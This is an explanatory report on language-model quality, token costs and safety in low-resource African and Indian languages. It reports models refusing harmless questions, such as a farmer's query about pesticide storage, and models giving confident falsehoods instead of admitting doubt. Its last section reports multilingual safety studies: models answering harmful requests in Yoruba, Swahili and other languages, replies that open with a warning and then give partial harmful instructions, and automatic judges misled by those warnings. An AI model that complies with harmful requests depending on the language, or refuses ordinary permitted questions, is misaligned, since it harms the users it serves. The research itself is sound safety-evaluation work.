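The main cause is probably a shortage of training text. MADLAD-400, a widely used collection of training text, has 1.8 billion English documents. Belay and colleagues found that some of the ten African languages they checked had less than 0.01 per cent of that number, or fewer than 180,000 documents. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, point out that Icelandic has a strong presence on the web despite having few speakers, while Saraiki, a language of Pakistan, has very little web presence despite having millions.

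A model may fail to retain what rarely appears in its training text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to reduce its errors. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. A fact that appears 10,000 times repeatedly pushes the parameters in the same direction, while one that appears three times gives them only a few small pushes, which adjustments from more common text can undo. The same is true of the words and grammar of a language that is rare in the training text.

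The languages in a model also have to share a fixed number of parameters. When developers add languages to a model without making it larger, its average performance tends to fall, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. A model represents more features than it can keep fully separate, so some interfere with one another. Badhe and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that rare features suffer most from this interference. Larger models can keep more features separate, which helps explain why frontier models perform better in Igbo than small models do.

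The available text in these languages is often poor. Zamir and colleagues found formatting errors and incoherent passages in the web collection they used, even though automatic filters had already cleaned it. Tokenizers may make learning even harder when they break words into many short fragments.

### Everyday knowledge in Ethiopia and the United States

A model can answer a physics question in Amharic using what it learned from English text, but it can't do this for facts that hardly anyone has written down in English, such as what Ethiopian children eat between meals.

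BLEnD, a 2024 test, measures this kind of knowledge in 16 countries and regions, including the United States, Ethiopia, northern Nigeria and the Indian state of Assam. People from each place answered questions about food, sport, family, school, holidays and work. For example, they named a common snack for preschool children. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches one that local people gave.

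GPT-4, the best model in the study, had scores that differed by up to 57 percentage points between places, with the United States near the top and Ethiopia near the bottom. Models did better when asked in the local language if plenty of text existed in it, and better in English if little did. An Ethiopian who asks in Amharic about Ethiopian life may therefore get a worse answer, because models are less accurate both on that subject and in that language. Translating the question into English helps only with the language.

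Badhe and colleagues describe a test called CPopQA, on which models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse with holidays in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and the models in the table above get 87 to 90 per cent of exam questions right in Amharic. These scores are weak evidence that the models know much more about Ethiopia, because the questions have little to do with the country. Reviewers for the Global-MMLU project judged that, in a sample of MMLU questions, 28 per cent needed culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 85 per cent concerned North America or Europe.

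### Teaching a model Chichewa

Developers can improve a model's command of one language by training it further. BYOL, short for "Bring Your Own Language", is a method for doing this from Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft. They tried it on Māori and on Chichewa, which is widely spoken in Malawi. Fewer than 4 per cent of Malawians speak English, so most of them can't simply switch to it when a chatbot fails. The method has five steps:

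1. Count the words available in the language in a large, filtered collection of web text. Zamir and colleagues consider 5 million to 2 billion words enough to train on. With less than that, they recommend translating questions into English instead.
2. Choose a model and a translation system to start from. The researchers had several candidates translate 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back, then measured how well the meaning survived. Google's Gemma 3 was the best of the open models, and Microsoft's Azure Translator was the best translation system.
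3. Assemble the training text in equal parts from Chichewa web pages, English educational pages translated into Chichewa, and English pages that keep the model from losing its English. A large language model rewrites all of it to remove errors and harmful material. The Chichewa mixture came to about 433 million tokens.
4. Train the model on this text, then on questions and answers in both languages, so that it learns to follow instructions in Chichewa.
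5. Merge the new Chichewa model with Google's ordinary chat version of Gemma, which already follows instructions and has had safety training.

The merging is simple arithmetic, because the models started from the same parameters. If *G* is the original model, *C* the ordinary chat version and *E* the Chichewa version, the merged model *M* is:

*M* = *G* + α(*C* − *G*) + β(*E* − *G*)

Each bracket contains the parameter changes from one kind of training. The researchers choose α and β to set how much of each change to keep, and the merging needs no further training.

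After training partly on machine-translated Chichewa, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma's average score on 13 Chichewa tests rose from 44.5 to 55.5 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for the standard 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Its English hardly got worse. Most of the 13 tests were also machine-translated, which may have given it an advantage. But the gain was just as large on a professionally translated short version of Global-MMLU, from 55.0 to 66.2 per cent.

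Zamir and colleagues also changed a smaller model's training data one step at a time, which helps separate the causes of the gap. The model averaged 40.0 before any extra training and 48.8 after training on unedited Chichewa web pages. Cleaning those pages raised the average to 49.4, adding English raised it to 49.6, and adding the translated pages raised it to 51.8. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from unedited Chichewa text, and cleaning that text added less than a point. For Chichewa, at least, the shortage of text seems to have mattered much more than its quality.

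Small models built with BYOL still fall short of frontier models. The best Chichewa model scored 66 per cent on the short version of Global-MMLU, while the frontier models in the table scored 79 to 88 on the full version. In a separate comparison, another model rated its answers about as good as those of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. BYOL is most useful to people who need a small model they can run themselves.

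Translating questions into English and the answers back requires a good translation system, which many languages lack. Zamir and colleagues built their own for Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada with too little text for direct training. Translating this way improved accuracy by about 14 per cent over asking the model in Inuktitut.

Belay and colleagues started from dictionaries instead, which exist for about three-quarters of the world's languages. They used 194,700 entries in ten African languages to generate practice conversations between a student and a language tutor, then trained two open models on the conversations. The models' ratings as tutors improved by 1.8 to 15.5 per cent, but GPT-5.2 gave the ratings, and they measured tutoring quality, not general knowledge.

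### What the scores can hide

Translation errors can make a model's test score too low or too high. If a mistranslation makes a question impossible to answer, the model unfairly loses a mark. A stiff, literal translation may be easier for a model trained mostly on English than natural writing would be. Anthropic notes that human translation matters most for languages with few digital resources, but translators for those languages are also the hardest to find.

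These tests leave out most languages. Global-MMLU includes nine low-resource African languages, out of roughly 2,000 languages on the continent, and no Thai, Burmese, Khmer or Lao. Developers may know little about how their models perform in the languages it omits, and since those languages tend to have less text, the true gaps in accuracy are probably wider than the published ones. Global PIQA, a newer test of common sense, covers more than 100 languages, and speakers of each language wrote its questions in that language.

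Even when a model scores well in a language, the test may leave out some of that language's speakers. Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters on their phones, and Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which models did worse on such messages than on the same languages in their own scripts. The models often seemed to identify the user's meaning correctly but still gave a worse response. Tests in one standard written form also leave out regional dialects and messages that mix languages.

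Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can read a language, but a chatbot also has to write it. Before training on Chichewa text, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored 40 out of 100 when translating from Chichewa into English and 23 when translating into Chichewa, on a measure of overlap with human translations. After training, it scored 48 into English and 49 into Chichewa. Frontier models write much better than this small one, but a good exam score in Igbo doesn't show that a model can explain something clearly in Igbo. For example, several models score as well in Hindi as in English on MILU, yet *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* found that models gave worse answers to open questions in Hindi.

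Scores based only on the percentage of correct answers also treat "I don't know" the same as a confident falsehood. "I don't know" might lead the woman with the feverish child to go to the clinic, while a falsehood might keep her at home. Badhe and colleagues report that models often respond to questions on rare topics with fluent but false statements instead of expressing doubt. A better model may not be more cautious. In Anthropic's tests on factual questions, Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, declined to answer less often than its predecessor and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Developers could publish the same breakdown for each language, so that a clinic choosing a chatbot in Hausa could see how often each one gives a wrong answer and how often it declines to answer.

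## How many tokens the same text takes in African languages

A clinic that pays for a chatbot by the token pays more for advice in Hausa than in English, because the same advice takes more tokens in Hausa. With the tokenizer that OpenAI uses for GPT-5, most African languages in Latin script need between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many tokens as English for the same meaning. Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script, needs almost six times as many. These are estimates, because the most detailed count for African languages measured tokens per word, and languages differ in how much meaning a word carries. A better tokenizer vocabulary can remove most of the extra tokens. On Google's open model Gemma 4, Amharic needs about twice as many tokens as English.

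### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The method begins with one token for each of these 256 values, which is enough to represent any text in any script. A program then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text and joins the two into a new token. In a mostly English sample, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and then "th" and "e" become "the". The program repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want, about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-5.

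Each new token joins the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in the sample, so the languages in the sample compete for places in the vocabulary. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its vocabulary had a single token for "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", probably from an online shop's software, but none for the common Arabic word for "why", which the tokenizer split into separate letters.

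A rare script raises the token count further. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, a letter in N'Ko (a script some West Africans use for Manding languages such as Bambara) takes two, and a character in the Ethiopic script of Amharic and Tigrinya takes three. The Amharic greeting "selam" is three characters in Ethiopic script but nine bytes, so a tokenizer that has not learned to combine Ethiopic bytes would split it into nine tokens. Hausa and Zulu use Latin letters, so a tokenizer can at least reuse pieces it learned from English.

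### Somide's count of 20 African languages

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counted tokens in 20 African languages with 11 tokenizers. It used parallel texts, which have the same meaning in every language, so differences in token counts can't come from the subject matter. The main set is 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200+, a collection that professional translators put into about 200 languages. FLORES-200+ doesn't include Nigerian Pidgin, so the main results cover 19 of the 20 languages.

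His basic measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

*F* = number of tokens ÷ number of words

The token premium per word compares a language's fertility with that of English on the same tokenizer:

*P* = *F*(language) ÷ *F*(English)

On GPT-5's tokenizer, English takes 1.22 tokens per word and Zulu takes 2.75, a premium of 2.26 times the English figure. The median premium for the 19 languages is 1.88. Hausa and Afrikaans have the lowest, at 1.35, while Amharic has 7.36 and N'Ko 8.92. Every language took more tokens per word than English on every tokenizer. The lowest premium was 1.29, for Swahili on BLOOM, an open model designed for many languages.

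Ten of the 11 tokenizers produced between 10.7 and 10.9 tokens per N'Ko word. This narrow range suggests that they had learned almost nothing of the script and were splitting it into single bytes. Nigerian Pidgin, which takes most of its words from English, had a premium of only 1.03 per word in a separate set of news articles.

Somide checked his results on a second set of texts, SIB-200, and found a correlation of 0.9998. That is weak confirmation, because SIB-200 is built from FLORES. The news articles, a better check, gave a correlation of 0.998 across 12 languages, although Yoruba's premium rose from 1.85 to 2.05. None of these texts resembles a short, informal chat message.

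### Tokens per word and tokens for the same meaning

The ratio of two languages' tokens per word equals the ratio of tokens for the same text only if both versions have the same number of words. Zulu often joins into one word what English spreads over several. If a 20-word English sentence had a 14-word Zulu translation, for example, the English would take 24.4 tokens at 1.22 per word, and the Zulu would take 38.5 at 2.75 per word. The Zulu version would need 1.58 times as many tokens, even though Zulu uses 2.26 times as many tokens per word.

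Somide nevertheless presents his premium as what speakers pay for the same meaning. His cost model multiplies each language's tokens per word by the same 1,000 words, as if every translation were equally long. The premium for equal meaning needs one more factor:

premium for equal meaning = *P* × (words in the language ÷ words in English)

Petrov and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing token totals for the same text. They took about 2,000 parallel sentences from an earlier release of FLORES and divided each language's total by the English total. They warned against comparing languages by tokens per word, because words carry different amounts of meaning and some languages don't separate words with spaces. The amount of meaning per word also varies among Indian languages. *Semantically Cohesive Word Grouping in Indian Languages* (2025) gives the example of Malayalam, which attaches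 several units of meaning to one word.

Both studies measured GPT-4's tokenizer on largely the same sentences, so dividing one result by the other gives a rough idea of how many words each language uses. For every 20 words in English, the translations have about 15 in Zulu and 26 in Sesotho. The last column of this table uses these proportions to turn Somide's premiums on GPT-5's tokenizer into estimates for equal meaning:

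| Tokens relative to English | GPT-4, per word (Somide) | GPT-4, equal meaning (Petrov and colleagues) | GPT-5, per word (Somide) | GPT-5, equal meaning (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 2.00 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| Sesotho | 1.68 | 2.21 | 1.40 | 1.8 |
| Igbo | 2.11 | 2.44 | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| Swahili | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 2.96 | 1.85 | 2.2 |
| Xhosa | 2.78 | 2.06 | 2.22 | 1.6 |
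| Zulu | 2.90 | 2.20 | 2.26 | 1.7 |
| Tigrinya | 8.86 | 7.80 | 6.79 | 6.0 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.68 | 7.36 | 5.8 |

The correction lowers the median only from 1.88 to about 1.7, and text in the Ethiopic script still takes far more tokens than text in the Latin script. But it changes how the languages rank. Zulu takes many more tokens per word than Sesotho, a difference that Somide attributes to Zulu's denser word structure. The two languages are related and have similar grammar, but Sesotho spelling separates many short elements that Zulu spelling joins together. They need about the same number of tokens to express the same meaning.

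### One chatbot's bill, delay and context window

In one of Somide's scenarios, a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-5 handles a million queries a month. Each query and each reply is 1,000 words long, or 1,218 tokens in English. At Somide's assumed prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, one English exchange costs about 1.5 cents, and a year's 12 million exchanges cost about $183,000. Amharic takes almost nine tokens per word, which raises his estimate for the year to $1.35 million.

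The input price looks too high. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, took their prices from OpenAI's own list in November 2026, which gave $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5. The figure of $2.50 matches the older GPT-4o. The lower price reduces every bill in the scenario by 10 per cent and leaves the ratios between languages unchanged. Correcting for the number of words as well brings the Amharic bill down to about $960,000:

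| | English | Amharic, per word (Somide) | Amharic, equal meaning (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each query | 1,218 | 8,969 | about 7,100 |
| Annual cost at Somide's prices | $183,000 | $1,345,000 | about $1,070,000 |
| Annual cost at OpenAI's list price | $164,000 | $1,211,000 | about $960,000 |
| Time to generate the reply, relative to English | 1 | 7.36 | 5.8 |
| Content that fits in the context window, relative to English | 100% | 13.6% | 17% |

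The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed length of 1,000 words, which is about two printed pages and far more than most people would type to their bank. With 50 words each way, the annual bill would be about $8,000 in English and $48,000 in Amharic. Somide also assumes 1,000 words in a scenario about farming advice by SMS, although a single text message holds at most 160 characters.

A real service also sends the model instructions, earlier messages and sometimes documents with every query. If the instructions are in English, they cost the same whatever language the user writes in, so the total bill rises by less than the premium. The same is true of any reasoning the model does in English before it answers, which providers usually charge for as output. Suppose a model reasons for 1,000 tokens in English and then gives a reply equivalent to 100 English words. It would generate about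 1,120 tokens in total for an English reply and 1,710 for an Amharic one, only about 1.5 times as many.

Most of the delay comes from generating the reply. At 100 tokens per second, a reply of 100 English words takes 1.2 seconds, and its Amharic equivalent takes about 7. Reading a long question adds less delay. When Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, a small older model that only reads text, sentences in Shan, a language of Myanmar, had almost 19 times as many tokens as the English versions but took only about twice as long to process. The user's mobile data bill hardly changes, because the tokenizer runs in the data centre.

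By Somide's figures, a context window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English, but Amharic text equivalent to only about 18,000. A mother's question about her child's fever fits easily in either language. The limit matters to an organisation that wants to have the model process a long treatment manual or months of conversation, although many newer models have much larger windows.

Organisations may save more by changing models than the token premium costs them. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a customer-support chatbot in India handling 100,000 conversations. On GPT-4o, it would cost about 56,600 rupees in English and 283,600 in Odia, which has one of the highest premiums among Indian languages. On a model from the Indian company Sarvam, the Odia version would cost about 5,100 rupees, less than a tenth of the cost of the English version on GPT-4o. They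 did not compare the quality of the answers, so the cheaper service may be worse.

### Whether extra tokens make answers worse

When a tokenizer cuts a word into fragments, the model has to work out the word's meaning from pieces that also occur in many unrelated words, which could make it less accurate. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on AfriMMLU, the multiple-choice part of IrokoBench, with questions in five subjects and 16 African languages. For each of ten models and each subject, they regressed the percentage of correct answers on fertility (tokens per word) across the languages, for a total of 50 regressions.

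In all 50 regressions, accuracy was lower where fertility was higher. The relationship was statistically significant in 24, and in 12 after correction for the large number of tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a fall in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. In 14 of the others, fertility accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy. All the models answered the same questions in the same languages, so the 50 results are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

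A shortage of text could produce this pattern even if splitting words into fragments did no harm. Models are less accurate in languages with little training text, and those languages are usually also rare in the tokenizer's sample, so they get few tokens of their own. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. Their measure has the same weakness as Somide's, because tokens per word depend partly on spelling.

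Somide found no such relationship. Across 15 languages, the correlation between the premium per word and GPT-4o's average score on three tests was 0.04. Wolof had a low premium of 1.52 but scored only 37.0 per cent, while Amharic, with a premium of 7.36, scored 59.3. He suggests that Amharic is better represented in the training text. With 15 languages he could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Amharic was the only one with a very high premium.

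The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Only one of the five GPT-4o regressions that Lundin and colleagues ran was significant, and it was no longer significant after correction. To settle the cause, researchers would have to train two models on the same text with different tokenizers and compare their accuracy in the same language.

Lundin and colleagues also say that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training, which is probably an overestimate. A model compares each token with the others in the same stretch of text, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the stretch's length. But developers usually cut training text into stretches of a fixed length, so doubling the number of tokens doubles the number of stretches and roughly doubles the cost.

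### What better vocabularies achieve

A new vocabulary can greatly reduce a language's token premium. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and trained on far more multilingual text. Somide found that Amharic's premium per word fell from 9.67 to 3.05. Gemma 4, which has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, has an Amharic premium of 2.47 per word, or about 2.0 when comparing texts with the same meaning.

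A large vocabulary helps a script only if some of the tokens are for that script. For N'Ko, Gemma 4 has a premium per word of 8.73, hardly better than GPT-4's tokenizer, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 has a premium of 5.96 with a vocabulary of only 152,000 tokens. No tokenizer is best for every language. Across the African languages in Latin script, the average premium per word is 1.79 for GPT-5's tokenizer and 1.99 for Gemma 4's, so a service for Yoruba speakers would need more tokens on Gemma.

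In Somide's scenario, moving the Amharic chatbot from GPT-5 to Gemma 4 cuts the annual bill from $1,345,000 to $49,500. Gemma's tokenizer reduces the bill about threefold, and its lower price per token reduces it a further ninefold. Somide argues that organisations can choose a tokenizer on cost without expecting worse answers, because he found no correlation between token premium and accuracy. But he compared different languages on one model, GPT-4o, so his result can't show whether Gemma 4 answers as well as GPT-5 in Amharic.

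In India, OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o brought large savings for most languages. Arimbur and colleagues counted total tokens on parallel sentences, so their premiums are for equal meaning:

| Tokens relative to English, equal meaning | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
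| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Santali's token premium rose slightly with OpenAI's new tokenizer, but Sarvam's tokenizer uses fewer than twice as many tokens for Santali as for English. The script therefore doesn't make a premium of 13 unavoidable. OpenAI's new tokenizer also removed most of the advantage of typing Indian languages in Latin letters. Hindi in Latin letters took 40 per cent as many tokens as the same text in its own script on GPT-4's tokenizer, but takes 8 per cent more on GPT-4o's.

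A vocabulary can make room for other languages without adding many tokens to English text, because the last tokens to enter it stand for rare words and fragments. Petrov and colleagues calculated that English text would need only about 10 per cent more tokens with a vocabulary a third the size of GPT-4's. They propose building a separate tokenizer for each language, then filling a shared vocabulary by repeatedly adding the most useful token for the language with the highest premium.

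*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* reports on about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language reduced the differences in token counts between languages, but simply enlarging the vocabulary did not. Allowing tokens to cross the spaces between words also reduced the differences. Most tokenizers forbid this, so even a phrase as common as "of the" takes at least two tokens.

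*A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) describes a tokenizer trained on dedicated text for each language, with tokens that can span several words. With a vocabulary the same size as GPT-4o's, it produced fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer in 161 of 204 languages, and 6 per cent fewer in English. With a vocabulary of 524,288 tokens, it produced fewer in every language except German, including every African language in the set.

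At a fixed size, though, a tokenizer's gains in one language come partly from losses in others. A later version still trailed GPT-4o's tokenizer in 44 languages. When the researchers added training text in those languages, it overtook GPT-4o's in 33 of them but fell behind in eight other languages. They have not yet trained a language model with any of these tokenizers, so such a model's accuracy is unknown.

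Developers can't easily give an existing model a new tokenizer, because the model was trained with the old one's tokens. A provider could instead keep the old tokenizer in the model and bill by the token count from a fairer one. Petrov and colleagues point out that this would lower the price but would not reduce the delay or fit more text in the context window.

Some of the newest models use the same tokenizer as earlier ones. In their Indian study, Arimbur and colleagues report that OpenAI's current models still use GPT-4o's tokenizer and that DeepSeek's V4 models split ordinary text exactly as V3 did. An organisation that upgrades within either family may get better answers in Amharic, but it will need as many tokens as before for the same text. Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, but both offer a service that counts the tokens in a text. A clinic could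 submit the same leaflet in Amharic and in English and compare the totals before choosing a model.

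## Whether safety training in English carries over to other languages

Safety training in English seems to carry over to other languages that a model handles well, but much less to those it can barely use. In 2026 tests, one leading model's responses to harmful requests were about as safe in Hindi, Arabic and Mandarin as in English. But a smaller open model that refused 95 per cent of harmful requests in English refused fewer than 40 per cent in Yoruba. Researchers have published little about the safety of leading models in African languages other than Swahili.

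Poor transfer can hurt ordinary users. The model might give them harmful advice that it would have withheld in English, such as to replace a medicine with a worthless remedy. It might also refuse a harmless question, such as a farmer's question about how to store a pesticide safely, because it mentions poison.

### Why developers expected it to carry over

Developers usually add safety training after a model has learned from its main body of text. They show it examples of good replies, or have it write several replies and reward the better ones. This training rarely takes place outside English, and then only in a few languages with plenty of text, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers.

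There were good reasons to expect safety training in English to carry over to other languages. A model uses the same parameters for every language, and one that learns to follow instructions in English can often follow them in others. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, cite studies in which English safety training also made models decline more harmful requests in other languages. They also cite evidence that models process other languages partly through English. If a Swahili request activates the same concept of harm as its English translation, the model should refuse it too.

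Safety training on English examples could teach a model to react only to English phrasings of a dangerous request. The model might then understand the same request in Swahili and answer it anyway. Oppong and colleagues examined the internals of three small open models to find out whether the concept of harm carries over between languages.

### The refusal signal in four African languages

Do-Not-Answer is an English collection of questions that a responsible model should decline. Researchers wrote two versions of it in each of four languages: Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers produced the literal version by correcting a machine translation. They produced the localised version by rewording each question as people in their own community would ask it, while keeping the harmful intent. If models declined the literal questions but not the localised ones, unfamiliar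 local phrasing would be the likely cause.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) turns every token into a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues recorded the list for the prompt's last token at layer 16, about halfway through each model. They averaged these lists over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. Researchers call the result the refusal direction, because earlier work found that it controls whether a model refuses:

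*r*(English) = average for harmful English prompts − average for harmless English prompts

They calculated the same difference for each African language, then the share of the English direction that it retained. For Swahili:

share retained = (*r*(English) · *r*(Swahili)) ÷ (*r*(English) · *r*(English))

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. If each list had only two numbers, an English direction of (4, 2) and a Swahili one of (1, 1) would give 6 ÷ 20, or 30 per cent. A share of 100 per cent would mean harmful Swahili prompts move the numbers as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. A negative share means the Swahili prompts move the numbers the opposite way.

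In Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, the literal Swahili prompts give 4.73 ÷ 17.32, or 27 per cent. No other combination of language and model reaches 10 per cent, and half of the 12 results for literal prompts are negative:

| Share of the English refusal direction retained (literal / localised prompts) | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% / 27.7% | −7.4% / −7.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
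| Twi | 5.8% / 4.9% | 3.7% / 2.4% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Amharic | −7.4% / −7.6% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −1.6% / −3.7% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 1.0% / −2.2% |

Local phrasing made little difference. It lowered the share in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by much more than three points. Plain translations did almost as badly, so unfamiliar idioms can't be the main cause.

The shares may be too low, however, because the harmless prompts came from different collections. The English ones came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a set of translated sentences, and the rest from the Aya project. The calculated direction therefore also reflects any difference in topic or style between the harmful and harmless prompts, and that difference varies by language. Translating the same harmless English prompts into all four languages would remove this problem.

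Oppong and colleagues tested models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters, which had no explicit safety training in African languages. Their results are therefore weak evidence about frontier models. They acknowledge that by fragmenting Amharic, the tokenizers probably distort the signal before the model can assess harm. They only observed the signal, so they can't show that its weakness causes harmful answers.

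Their evidence on behaviour is weaker. They calculated the probability that a model would reply with one of a list of standard refusals, which averaged about 1 per cent, and concluded that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8 per cent of cases. This calculation misses refusals that are worded differently, and they give no English figure for comparison. In one of their own examples, Llama turned down a Swahili request by saying it was unable to help, which a list of standard refusals could easily miss.

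Native speakers who read the replies found many of them useless. One model answered a Twi question with an invented Bible verse, another replied to Twi in French, and Mistral produced strings of characters that were not Amharic words. In one Swahili case, Mistral offered to help with a crime after declining the same request in English. Oppong and colleagues take this as proof that the model understood the request, but the note beside the example records only "limited understanding".

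### Where refusals do carry over

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports the opposite result. Across most of the 14 languages studied, a refusal direction calculated in one language also controlled refusals in the others. Models still answered more harmful requests in other languages than in English, because their internal signals separated harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly in those languages.

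Yoruba was the only language among the 14 that was clearly low-resource, and transfer to it was limited. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. She tested Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, about twice the size of the models in the African study. The separation score in this table would be 1 if the model's internal signals put harmful and harmless prompts in two distinct groups, and is near 0 where the groups overlap:

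| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Only Belarusian had a refusal direction nearly parallel to the English one. Belarusian has about 5 million native speakers and Yoruba 47 million, so the number of speakers can't explain the ranking. Belarusian has more digital resources than the other three, and its closeness to Russian may help too.

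These rates overstate the danger to users because they include every reply that was not a refusal, including muddled ones. In Belarusian, the model did not refuse 24.7 per cent of requests, but Ivanova's separate measure of successful attacks was 16 per cent.

Safety training in low-resource languages is possible but difficult. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, are right only 49 to 50 per cent of the time in these languages. This is no better than a coin toss, so a model could learn little from the scores. They favour including safety material in the main training text, and report that this reduces harmful output by 78 to 89 per cent.

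Developers can also make a finished model safer, at lower cost. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes a method that finds the parts of a model most responsible for harmful answers in each language and adjusts only those. Changing about 3 per cent of the parameters improved safety in ten languages, including Bengali and Swahili, without reducing the models' general ability.

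### How larger models respond to harmful requests

The most quoted figures come from Shen and colleagues' 2024 study of GPT-4 and are now out of date. Lucas and colleagues give the rate of harmful content as 1 per cent in English and 35 per cent in low-resource languages, including 32 per cent in Hausa and 38 per cent in Igbo. They also attribute some of that study's findings to GPT-5, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until 2025.

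Governments have since organised a broader test, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work, with participants from Kenya, Japan, the European Union and elsewhere. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Native speakers then judged whether each reply was safe and relevant.

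The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open and neither a frontier model by 2026. On average, 85.1 per cent of replies from one model and 73.7 per cent from the other were acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese, which are not low-resource languages, also trailed English. On privacy, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and about 14 for the other.

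The two models' scores in Swahili were up to 31 points apart in some categories, so the choice of model would have made a large difference to Swahili users. Replies in Swahili, Telugu and three other languages sometimes opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. Replies in Swahili, Telugu and Farsi were also more often invented or meaningless.

The warnings often misled the language model that the institutes used as an automatic judge. It accepted many replies that people rejected, and it disagreed with them on 15.0 per cent of Telugu replies and 18.9 per cent of Japanese ones. Most larger studies rely on such judges, which is a reason for caution about their results. The participants used two judges in a later exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

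Human annotators were not perfectly reliable either. Most languages had few of them, and some annotators changed their verdicts when they saw a reply again. Translation could also alter the request. One Malay prompt used a neutral word for copying where the English word implied forgery, so the request sounded more innocent.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that models are not always less safe in low-resource languages than in English. They tested 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 315 harmful requests in ten languages, and collected ten answers to each request, for a total of 1.9 million. Of these configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. Averaged over all its configurations, xAI's Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 per cent of requests in English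 and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. GPT models, however, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

Failure to understand the question does not seem to explain why Grok declined in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues had another model check the answers for signs of incomprehension, which appeared in only 2.2 per cent of them. Correcting for this changed the failure rates by less than a percentage point.

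The count of 22 is less striking than it sounds, because most of the configurations are the same models at different randomness settings. Sixteen are versions of Grok, and four are versions of DeepSeek, which failed on only about 3 per cent of requests overall, so its results can differ between languages by only a few answers. Still, the result shows that English can be a model's weakest language when its developer has trained it to refuse less.

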